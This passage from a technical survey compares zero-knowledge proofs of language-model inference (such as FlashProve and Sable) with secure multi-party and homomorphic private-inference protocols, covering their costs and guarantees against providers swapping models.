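*NanoZK* (2026) shortens the wait for a proof by producing a separate one for each layer. The server first runs the whole model and fixes the values that pass between layers. A chain of hashes then ties the proofs together, so that the server can't combine one layer's proof with a neighbouring layer's proof from a different run. Once the chain is in place, separate machines can prove all the layers at the same time. For a model with 12 layers, a verifier needs about 22 milliseconds to check the proofs one after another, or about 2 milliseconds to check them in parallel.

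DeepProve, another 2026 system, proves inference at about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and about 86 for Gemma 3, a newer model from Google. That is 20 to 60 times faster than earlier systems. Spreading the work over several machines raises the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens per minute. Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds.

Some published speeds are hard to assess. In August 2026, the company Attestable announced 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company labelled its benchmarks "alpha" and had not said which proof system it used. As of 12 August, nobody else could rerun the tests or review the method's security.

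### FlashProve

Anthropic published FlashProve in November 2026 with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Its test model, Llama 4 Maverick, is a mixture of experts, meaning that each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Maverick has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 to 17 billion per token, and FlashProve's proving work depends on the smaller number. The system keeps the weights in main memory, which must hold about 290 gigabytes, and sends them to the GPU about one layer at a time.

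A single H100 processes about 110 tokens per second, but only if it proves many requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) lists speeds from the project's performance guide. A batch of 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each takes 221 to 226 seconds, or 111 tokens per second. A single request takes about a minute, at 17 tokens per second. A batch of 64 reaches 123 tokens per second but is unreliable on GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory, according to the guide. Each request can have at most 1,024 tokens in total, which rules out many ordinary uses, such as questions about a long document.

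Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that only one system before FlashProve had proved inference for Maverick, and that it needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster, although the two systems may not have run on the same hardware.

Proving still takes much more computation than answering. Pogorelec gives the overhead as 72 times the GPU time of an ordinary server running vLLM, a popular program for running language models, on eight H100s. The overhead is 94 times when that server runs at its heaviest tested load. A provider that proved every request would therefore need 70 to 95 GPUs generating proofs for each GPU answering customers. If it proved only 1% of requests, chosen by clients after receiving their answers, the proofs would take slightly less GPU time than the answers. But a rare swap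 would then probably go unnoticed, as it would in an audit.

The client does much less work. It downloads 6.5 megabytes once per commitment and 18.78 megabytes per proof. It doesn't need a GPU to check a proof, which takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one.

What a proof establishes depends on the verifier's policy. Under the default policy, according to Solberg, the model reads a window of up to 1,024 tokens, and the proof covers only the next token, showing which one the model rates most probable. The speed of 110 tokens per second therefore counts the tokens that the model reads. Proving a batch of 24 requests, with one next token each, takes about 224 seconds, or roughly nine seconds per proven token. An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply, but accepts tokens that the model did not rate most probable.

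Constantin writes that each reply comes with a proof that the committed weights produced it, but the default policy leaves the earlier tokens of the reply unchecked. Neither the default policy nor the optional one checks that the server followed the rules for random sampling, and a reply that the server cut short passes as a complete shorter reply. A client who wants evidence about a whole reply should ask for the optional policy and find out how much it tolerates.

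Claude helped build FlashProve, and Claude's choices can be hard to audit, so the team used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the protocol accepts honest proofs, rejects false ones and hides the weights. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and showed that it accepts only statements that the security proof covers. The fast C++ verifier gave the same result on every test. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the protocol's paper, Lean definitions and running code all match. No formal proof covers the prover's code. Anthropic described the release as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda".

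### Sable

Sable proves more about each reply than FlashProve does, but it doesn't hide the weights. Its proof covers every token in the reply, the random choices and the stopping rule, for sequences of up to 16,384 tokens. Solberg measured these times on one RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU:

| Model | Tokens | Proving time | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 44 |
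| Qwen2.5-32B | four sequences of 4,096 | 253 s | 65 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 398 s | 41 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 | 121.8 s | 34 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | 84.7 s | 48 |

Proving four sequences together is faster per token, but whoever verifies the batch sees all four prompts. A provider can therefore batch requests from one client, but not from several clients who want to keep their prompts private from each other. In the longest sequence, attention accounts for about half the work, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones.

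Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture of experts that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token, yet Sable proves it only slightly faster than Qwen2.5-32B, which uses all of its parameters. On mixtures of experts, FlashProve is 6 to 11 times faster per active parameter and token than Sable is on Qwen3-30B-A3B. By this measure, Sable is about as fast on Qwen2.5-32B as FlashProve is on Maverick.

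Solberg also estimates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same tokens in Sable's own inference program. This ratio isn't directly comparable to FlashProve's 72 to 94, because FlashProve's baseline is vLLM, which many companies use to serve models, while Sable's is a program written for its integer model. A slower baseline would make the ratio smaller without making the proof faster.

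Sable's proofs would be inconvenient for a client because they are large and slow to check. The proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B is 134.8 mebibytes, seven times the size of a FlashProve proof, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. For the other runs and models, proofs reach 477 mebibytes and checking takes up to 56 seconds. Solberg sees these as proofs for auditors.

To make these proofs practical for everybody, Solberg plans to use recursion, in which the server checks its own proof and sends the client a short second proof that the check succeeded. A zero-knowledge version of the second proof would also hide the weight values that the first proof reveals. Most of the checking is hashing, which Solberg reduced from 17.8 million steps to 4.2 million. At the measured 2.8 microseconds per step, the central part of proving those steps would take about 12 seconds. Solberg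 has built that part, but not the rest of the recursive proof.

### Checking random samples of the real computation

FlashProve and Sable prove inference on an integer model, but providers normally serve a floating-point one. FlashProve-Next, by Song, leaves the provider's ordinary system unchanged and proves only a random sample of what that system did.

While the model runs, the system records the values that pass between blocks of the computation. Afterwards, the server commits to this record. A hash then selects the blocks to check, and blocks that take more computation are more likely to be selected. For each selected block, the proof recomputes the output from the recorded inputs and tests whether the recorded output is close enough.

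In the toy layer, the weights 0.75 and −0.5 turned the query (1.5, 1) into 0.625. If the allowed rounding error were 0.005, a server that calculates with less precision might record 0.627 and pass, but a server that had rounded the weight 0.75 up to 1 would record 1 and fail. Each check starts from the recorded inputs, so rounding errors can't build up from one layer to the next and the allowed error can stay small. When Song tested five models on recent GPUs, none of about 3.8 million checks rejected an honest result.

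Song also argues that integer models can leak information through failed proofs. If an honest server sometimes can't produce a proof because its floating-point answer differs from the integer model's, then whether a proof appears depends on hidden values inside the network. Over many queries, a client could learn something from the pattern of failures.

A sample can't rule out small errors, so the guarantee depends on two public thresholds. One limits the share of the computation that may be wrong, measured by the compute it takes, and the other limits the share of tokens that may break the sampling rule. Both are 50% by default, so a response can count as acceptable even if 49% of the computation is wrong.

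Song chose such a high default because the common swaps far exceed it. If a provider answers with a different model, practically every block is wrong. If it quantizes all the matrix products, 68% of blocks are wrong when the system counts each product separately, and 100% are wrong under Song's rule, which also considers neighbouring blocks.

The thresholds determine how many samples a proof needs. If at least half of the computation is wrong, each sample misses the errors with probability at most one half, and 105 samples all miss them with probability at most 2<sup>−105</sup>. A server can retry with new hashes, and Song allows for 2<sup>64</sup> attempts, which still leaves a chance of only about 2<sup>−41</sup>. A proof draws this number of samples from each of three groups:

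| Share of errors tolerated | Samples per proof | Proving cost compared with the default |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (default) | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 615 | 1.95 |
| 20% | 981 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 |

A clinic that would accept errors in at most a tenth of the computation would therefore pay almost seven times as much for each proof. With this method, a tolerance of zero requires the proof to check every block.

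If the random selection comes from an outside source, the server has fewer chances to retry, and 153 samples are enough for a weaker guarantee of about one in a million. With this setting, Song produced a proof for Qwen3-0.6B in 450.2 seconds on an RTX 6000D. The proof is 8 mebibytes, and a processor can check one that size in about 10 milliseconds. The method also passed all 14 of Song's tests with deliberate cheating. Proving time grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples, so the default 315 would take around 15 minutes.

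Song's 450-second result is slow for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Sable proves inference on a model about fifty times larger in a minute and a half, but it doesn't have to hide the weights. Song has demonstrated parts of the method on larger models, including one check on Qwen3-30B-A3B that took 1.49 seconds with the relevant weights public. Song has not yet proved that the version used for the 450-second result keeps the weights hidden.

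## Costs and guarantees compared

Zero-knowledge proofs and protocols like Conan both tie an answer to committed weights. Anyone can check a zero-knowledge proof, but the server has to read the query. Conan hides the query from the server, but only the client who holds the key can check the answer.

### What each method guarantees

The table compares Conan with a proof system that, like FlashProve, uses one published commitment and produces proofs that anyone can check.

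| | Conan | Zero-knowledge proof of inference |
|---|---|---|
| Query hidden from the server | Yes, even if the server cheats | No |
| Weights hidden from the client | Yes, if the client follows the protocol | Yes, whatever the client does |
| Answer tied to the committed weights | Yes | Yes |
| Same model for all clients | Only with a link to a published commitment | Yes, if all clients use the same published commitment |
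| Checkable by third parties | No | Yes |
| Checkable after the fact | No | Yes |
| Client must stay online | Yes, through every layer | No |
| If the server refuses | The client gets no answer, and the server has learned nothing about the query | The client may have an answer without a proof, and the server has read the query |

In the setup that Gong and colleagues describe, the query is part of the public statement, so outsiders who check a proof usually see the query too. *NanoZK* lets the provider hide the prompt from an auditor, who sees only a hash of it. *NanoZK* defines this hash without a salt, so an auditor could test guesses at a short prompt against it.

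In Conan, a cheating client can learn weights by garbling a circuit that leaks them, which a client that receives a proof can't do. However, the table's "yes" doesn't apply to Sable, and for FlashProve it holds for only a limited number of proofs per commitment.

Both methods tie the answer to the weights, but a proof system needs a lower error probability because the server can try many false proofs in private. A server that cheats in Conan gets only one attempt per session. Solberg puts the error of Sable's proof at 2<sup>−103</sup>, while Conan aims for 2<sup>−40</sup>.

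Third-party checks matter most when a dispute comes long after the answer. Suppose a patient sues a hospital over a diagnosis from two years ago. If the hospital kept the proof, it can show the court which committed model produced the diagnosis. A Conan client's records would prove nothing to a court, because the client could have invented them.

In Conan, the client's computer encrypts, decrypts and garbles throughout the inference, and the run fails if its connection drops. If the server produces a proof instead, the client can send its prompt, disconnect, and download the proof the next day.

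Neither method can force a server to respond. If a Conan session stops early, a client whose own computer and network worked knows that the server is at fault, but an outsider can't tell which side stopped. A provider can avoid exposure by withholding a proof, but it has already seen the prompt, so the client's privacy is still lost.

### Where the costs fall

The next table shows the kinds of work each method requires. It can't be used to compare their speed, because the systems run very different models. Conan's figures are for one CIFAR-10 image on the fast network, and FlashProve's are for a 1,024-token request to Llama 4 Maverick.

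| | Conan | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| One-time commitment | 70.6 seconds and 129 MB for each client, including an accuracy proof on one image | 39 minutes for all clients together, and a 6.5 MB download for each |
| Server work per query | Encrypted products in every linear layer, and 173,000 ReLUs in garbled circuits | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary inference |
| Client work per query | Encryption and decryption in every linear layer, and garbling the 173,000 ReLUs | 17 to 21 seconds to check the proof |
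| Traffic per query | 1,510 MB | 18.8 MB |
| Delay before the answer | 43.5 seconds, or 7.9 with preparation | None for the answer, about a minute for the proof |

In Conan, the client's work grows with the size of the model. Chen and colleagues calculate that the client performs six encryptions or decryptions for each batch of multiplications that fits into one ciphertext. Checking a proof takes much less work than running the model.

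For 100 CIFAR-10 images, Conan takes 70.59 + 100 × 43.54 = 4,425 seconds on the fast network, or about 74 minutes, and uses 151 gigabytes of traffic. The commitment and accuracy proof make up 1.6% of the time and less than 0.1% of the traffic. On the slow network, the same work takes just over two hours.

The 1.6% is low because the accuracy proof covers only one test image. Proving accuracy on 1,000 images could take up to 20 hours, which would be 94% of the total time for 100 queries. The client would then have to send about 79,000 queries before the first phase fell to 2% of the total.

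### A proof for a similar small network

The accuracy proof also allows the closest comparison between the two methods, because it includes a zero-knowledge proof of inference on the same network and machines. The proof and the commitment together took 70.59 seconds and used 129 megabytes of traffic, compared with 43.54 seconds and 1,510 megabytes for a private query. A proof for one image takes at most about 1.6 times as long as a private query and needs less than a tenth of the traffic.

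Further proofs would probably be much faster than the first. A private query took almost six times as long on the CIFAR-10 network as on the smaller MNIST network, but the commitment and proof took only 1.2 times as long. This suggests that most of the 70.59 seconds is setup that doesn't depend on network size. Chen and colleagues give only a total for this phase, so the time for a second proof is unknown.

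That proof convinces only the client who holds the key. The closest comparison for a proof that anyone can check is zkGPT, which Solberg says takes about 22 seconds for GPT-2 on an ordinary processor. GPT-2 has over 100 million weights and, as a language model, uses different non-linear functions from a small image classifier. The hardware and arithmetic also differ. Still, a proof for the much smaller CIFAR-10 network would probably take less time than a private query in Conan.

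### Private inference for language models

Most private inference for language models assumes semi-honest parties. PUMA and Ditto split the work among three servers, while BOLT and BumbleBee need only the client and the provider. SHAFT (Kei and Chow, 2025) adds a trusted helper that prepares random values in advance.

*Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these systems with its own, in which three servers compute on shares of the query and the weights. A second version of Mosformer is actively secure and withstands one cheating server. The table splits the time on a 1-gigabit-per-second local network into preparation and the wait after the query arrives. BERT-base processes 128 tokens and GPT-2 processes 64, and each model has a little over 100 million weights.

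| System | Security | BERT-base: preparation + wait | BERT-base: total data | GPT-2: preparation + wait | GPT-2: total data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLT | Semi-honest | 0 + 533 s | 59.6 GB | – | – |
| BumbleBee | Semi-honest | 0 + 185 s | 6.4 GB | 0 + 124 s | 2.8 GB |
| SHAFT | Semi-honest | 39 + 171 s | 15.4 GB | 20 + 96 s | 8.3 GB |
| Mosformer | Semi-honest | 323 + 20 s | 41.6 GB | 160 + 10 s | 20.6 GB |
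| Mosformer | One server may cheat | 548 + 59 s | 72.0 GB | 274 + 39 s | 36.7 GB |

Cheng and colleagues reran BumbleBee and SHAFT on their own machines but took BOLT's figures from its paper. They emphasise waiting time, which is shorter in Mosformer, an actively secure system, than in any of the semi-honest two-party systems. But when preparation is included, Mosformer takes about ten minutes for BERT-base, more than three times as long as BumbleBee.

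Active security itself triples the wait for BERT-base but increases the total time by only 77%. On a faster network, PUMA took 44 seconds for BERT-base and Ditto took 31, without preparation. Mosformer, which is actively secure, took 26 seconds plus 109 for preparation.

For larger models, generation time depends heavily on the setup. Chen and colleagues cite 13.87 minutes and 5.64 gigabytes as the state of the art for generating one token with LLaMA-7B from an 8-token prompt. SIGMA, the system that Pal and colleagues used to hide test tokens in prompts, took 22 seconds to generate one token with Llama-2-7B from a 128-token prompt. But it relies on a trusted third party to prepare keys for function secret sharing.

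These keys let the parties apply a non-linear function with little communication. Suppose they hold shares of 10, and the third party has picked a random mask of 40. The parties add the mask and reveal the sum, 50, to each other. Each has a key for half of a function that subtracts 40 and then applies ReLU. Each evaluates its half at 50, and the results add up to 10. If they reused the mask for the value 12, they would see 52 and learn that the two values differ by 2, so every non-linear operation in every query needs new keys.

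Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, give key sizes of 17.1 gigabytes for one BERT-base query and 256 gigabytes for one LLaMA2-7B query. Sending 256 gigabytes would take more than seven minutes even on Conan's fast network. *FuseFSS* (2026) uses a compiler to turn a model's various non-linear operations into a small set of reusable steps, but it still relies on two servers that don't collude.

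Fully homomorphic encryption avoids this exchange of messages. The server can add and multiply encrypted numbers, so it can run the whole model on an encrypted prompt while the client is offline. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) implements Llama-2-7B this way. *Cachemir* (2026) adds an encrypted version of the cache that language models use to avoid reprocessing earlier tokens.

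This kind of encryption doesn't stop a server from swapping the model. *Cachemir* assumes a semi-honest server. *Cerium* (2025), which spreads encrypted inference over many GPUs, notes that the encryption keeps data confidential but doesn't guarantee correct computation, and treats servers that return wrong results as out of scope.

### Transformer protocols that withstand cheating

Chen and colleagues argue that Conan could run transformers too, but they haven't measured it. The main obstacle is the non-linear functions. A ReLU takes dozens of gates in a garbled circuit, while an exponential, a division or a reciprocal square root takes 3,000 to 11,000.

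Mosformer uses lookup tables for these functions instead. It first scales each input into a narrow range, which reduces the table for division from more than four billion entries to fewer than 4,096. The faster version lowered BERT-base's scores on three language tasks by at most 1.7% and raised GPT-2's perplexity by 2.4%. As with Arc's three-server protocols, a client has to trust at least two of the three servers.

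*SHARK* (Gupta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) made two-party inference with function secret sharing actively secure. It also depends on a trusted dealer, which adds authentication tags to the keys it sends. Xue and colleagues modelled a protocol of this type and estimated 37.6 gigabytes of key material for one BERT-base query, 2.2 times the semi-honest amount. Sending the keys took 37.6 of the 43.9 seconds per query. Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2026) use smaller keys in *LightShark* and report speeds 1.49 to 2.69 times SHARK's and 66.7% less communication for BERT-base.

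Xue and colleagues propose a small protected hardware module in each server, which generates the keys locally so that nobody has to send them. Their design, VIGOR-DFA, would answer a BERT-base query in 3.83 seconds. Each shared value carries three tags, so the servers do the linear arithmetic four times, once for the value and once for each tag. This is the main reason the design is 2.7 times slower than its semi-honest predecessor. These speeds come from a performance model, not a finished chip. The modules also see the client's input, so the client has to trust the hardware, and the security proof doesn't cover physical attacks on it.

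Two other results from 2026 reduce the overhead of active security more generally. *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for language models whose communication grows linearly with the number of parties, rather than quadratically as in earlier protocols. It ran up to 18.9 times faster than existing actively secure frameworks and used up to 103 times less communication. Li and Song (2026) present an actively secure protocol in the SPDZ family, where all parties but one may cheat. It sends four numbers per party for each multiplication, the same as the best semi-honest version. Earlier actively secure versions sent at least ten or needed homomorphic encryption.

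None of these papers lists a commitment to the weights as a feature. Mosformer's list of contributions doesn't include one, and the abstracts of LightShark and SMASH don't mention one. Xue and colleagues list input substitution as an attack that their definition of security permits or doesn't prevent. A provider could therefore follow any of these protocols exactly and still use the wrong model.

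Adding a commitment to Mosformer looks feasible. The servers could keep their shares of the weights and reuse them for every client, so the provider could change the model only by sending new shares, which the honest servers would notice. Clients would still need a published commitment to compare against, as in Arc.

The word "malicious" in a paper's title or abstract doesn't mean that its protocol prevents model swaps, even if the protocol uses a commitment. In CRISP, by Fang and colleagues, the word refers only to the clients.

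### Private queries that outsiders can check

Some clients need both hidden queries and evidence for third parties. Chen and colleagues explain that the two are hard to combine because secure computation splits the secrets between the parties, while a zero-knowledge proof assumes that the prover knows them all.

One way to avoid this is to publish commitments to the shares. *Publicly Accountable Robust Multi-Party Computation*, by Rivinius, Reisert and colleagues, describes a protocol in which several servers compute on shares and post commitments to them on a bulletin board that everyone can read. Anyone can use the commitments to check the values that each server reveals. Outsiders can detect a wrong result even if every server cheats, and can identify the servers responsible.

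Privacy still depends on some servers being honest. If any two of three servers can reconstruct the secrets, one cheating server can neither read the query nor block the result, but two that collude can read everything. Verification would show that they computed correctly, but not that they kept the query secret.

In Rivinius and colleagues' protocol, parties enter their inputs as ciphertexts. A provider could encrypt its weights once, post the ciphertexts, and have the servers reuse them for every query. The posted ciphertexts would then serve as a published commitment, though a large one.

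*Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* reports running times for a test network that alternates weighted sums with squaring, which is much easier to compute on shares than ReLU. Averaged over a large batch, one inference took 0.0036 seconds with ordinary SPDZ, 0.135 with Rivinius and colleagues' protocol, and 0.227 with the paper's own protocol. Public verification thus made inference roughly 40 to 60 times slower.

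The paper's protocol takes longer, but the extra time also provides protection against refusals. With the help of a semi-honest third party, the protocol recovers a cheating server's share in about 0.1 seconds, and the remaining servers finish the computation without a restart, whereas Conan can only stop the computation.

The same paper tested its protocol on a simple linear model that classifies breast tumours as benign or malignant. With all the servers in one place, the protocol took 0.077 seconds per patient, compared with about 0.005 for protocols without public verification. With the servers in three American regions, it was faster than the others, at 0.11 seconds compared with 0.42, because it handles many patients in each exchange of messages. The client supplied both the weights and the data in this test, whereas a provider with a private model would have to enter the weights itself.

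Several servers can also produce a zero-knowledge proof together. Each holds shares of the query and the weights, and they run the prover's algorithm as a secure computation. This produces an ordinary proof that anyone can check against the published commitment, although no single server saw the query. Much of the work in a sumcheck is addition and multiplication by public values, which each server can do on its own shares. The hash-based commitments in FlashProve and Sable are harder to use this way, because the servers would have to hash values that none of them holds in full. A KZG commitment is easier, since the servers can commit to their shares separately and combine the results.

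*Homomorphic Secret Sharing with Verifiable Evaluation* (Choudhuri, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies a related setting in which a client hands a computation to a group of untrusted servers. The input stays private as long as one server is honest, and the client can be sure the output is correct even when servers cheat.

*PrivaDE* splits the model into blocks rather than splitting the proof. The secure computation for the first block outputs a commitment to its result, and the proof for the next block has to start from the committed values, so neither side can change the data in between. But the model's owner receives the second block's output in the clear, so a clinic would need to know how much of a scan someone could reconstruct from it.

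The remaining option is for the server to run the committed model on the client's encrypted query and prove that the encrypted answer is correct. The query and the answer stay encrypted, so the server can publish the proof without exposing either. But the proof has to cover operations on ciphertexts, where a single multiplication in the model becomes arithmetic on polynomials with thousands of coefficients. It also has to cover the steps that keep the ciphertexts usable. This would add the proof's overhead to already slow inference, and neither *Cerium* nor *Cachemir* attempts it.

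### Which method suits which client

A hospital that must keep its scans secret needs private inference. If its model is a small classifier, a protocol like Conan, linked to a published commitment, keeps the scans private and ensures that the server uses the committed model. After preparation, a CIFAR-10 answer takes about 8 seconds. A thousand images would still take 15 hours of computation on one thread and 3 terabytes of traffic, and medical scans are much larger than CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 pixels. More threads would reduce the time but not the traffic.

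Actively secure protocols can run models the size of BERT on a hospital's clinical text, if the hospital can find servers or hardware it trusts and insists on a weight commitment. If it needs a model with billions of weights, it may do better to run an open one on its own machines, so that no provider can read the queries or swap the model.

Zero-knowledge proofs suit an API customer who is willing to show the provider the prompt. They don't slow down the ordinary service, and the customer can decide afterwards which answers to check. Solberg estimates that a Sable proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. A customer with 10,000 such requests a day would pay $640 to have them all proved, or $6.40 for a random 1%. If the provider swapped the model on 5% of requests, those 100 checks would have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one swap. For a closed model, the customer would need a system that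 hides the weights, such as FlashProve.

An auditor who has to convince others also needs proofs that anyone can check. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the example of an insurance company that passes an audit and publishes a commitment to its model. Each answer to a customer then comes with a proof that the certified model produced it. In this example, the company sees the audit data before it commits, but an auditor should require the commitment first, as Liang and colleagues do.

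Proofs that hide the prompt can keep an auditor's confidential test cases from the public but not from the company. To hide them from the company too, the auditor could use publicly verifiable secure computation, at least for simple models. Either way, the auditor needs the company's cooperation, which current rules may not require. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found none that covers service integrity from the customer's side. Until one does, customers and auditors have to write the commitment, and the duty to answer requests for proofs, into their contracts.
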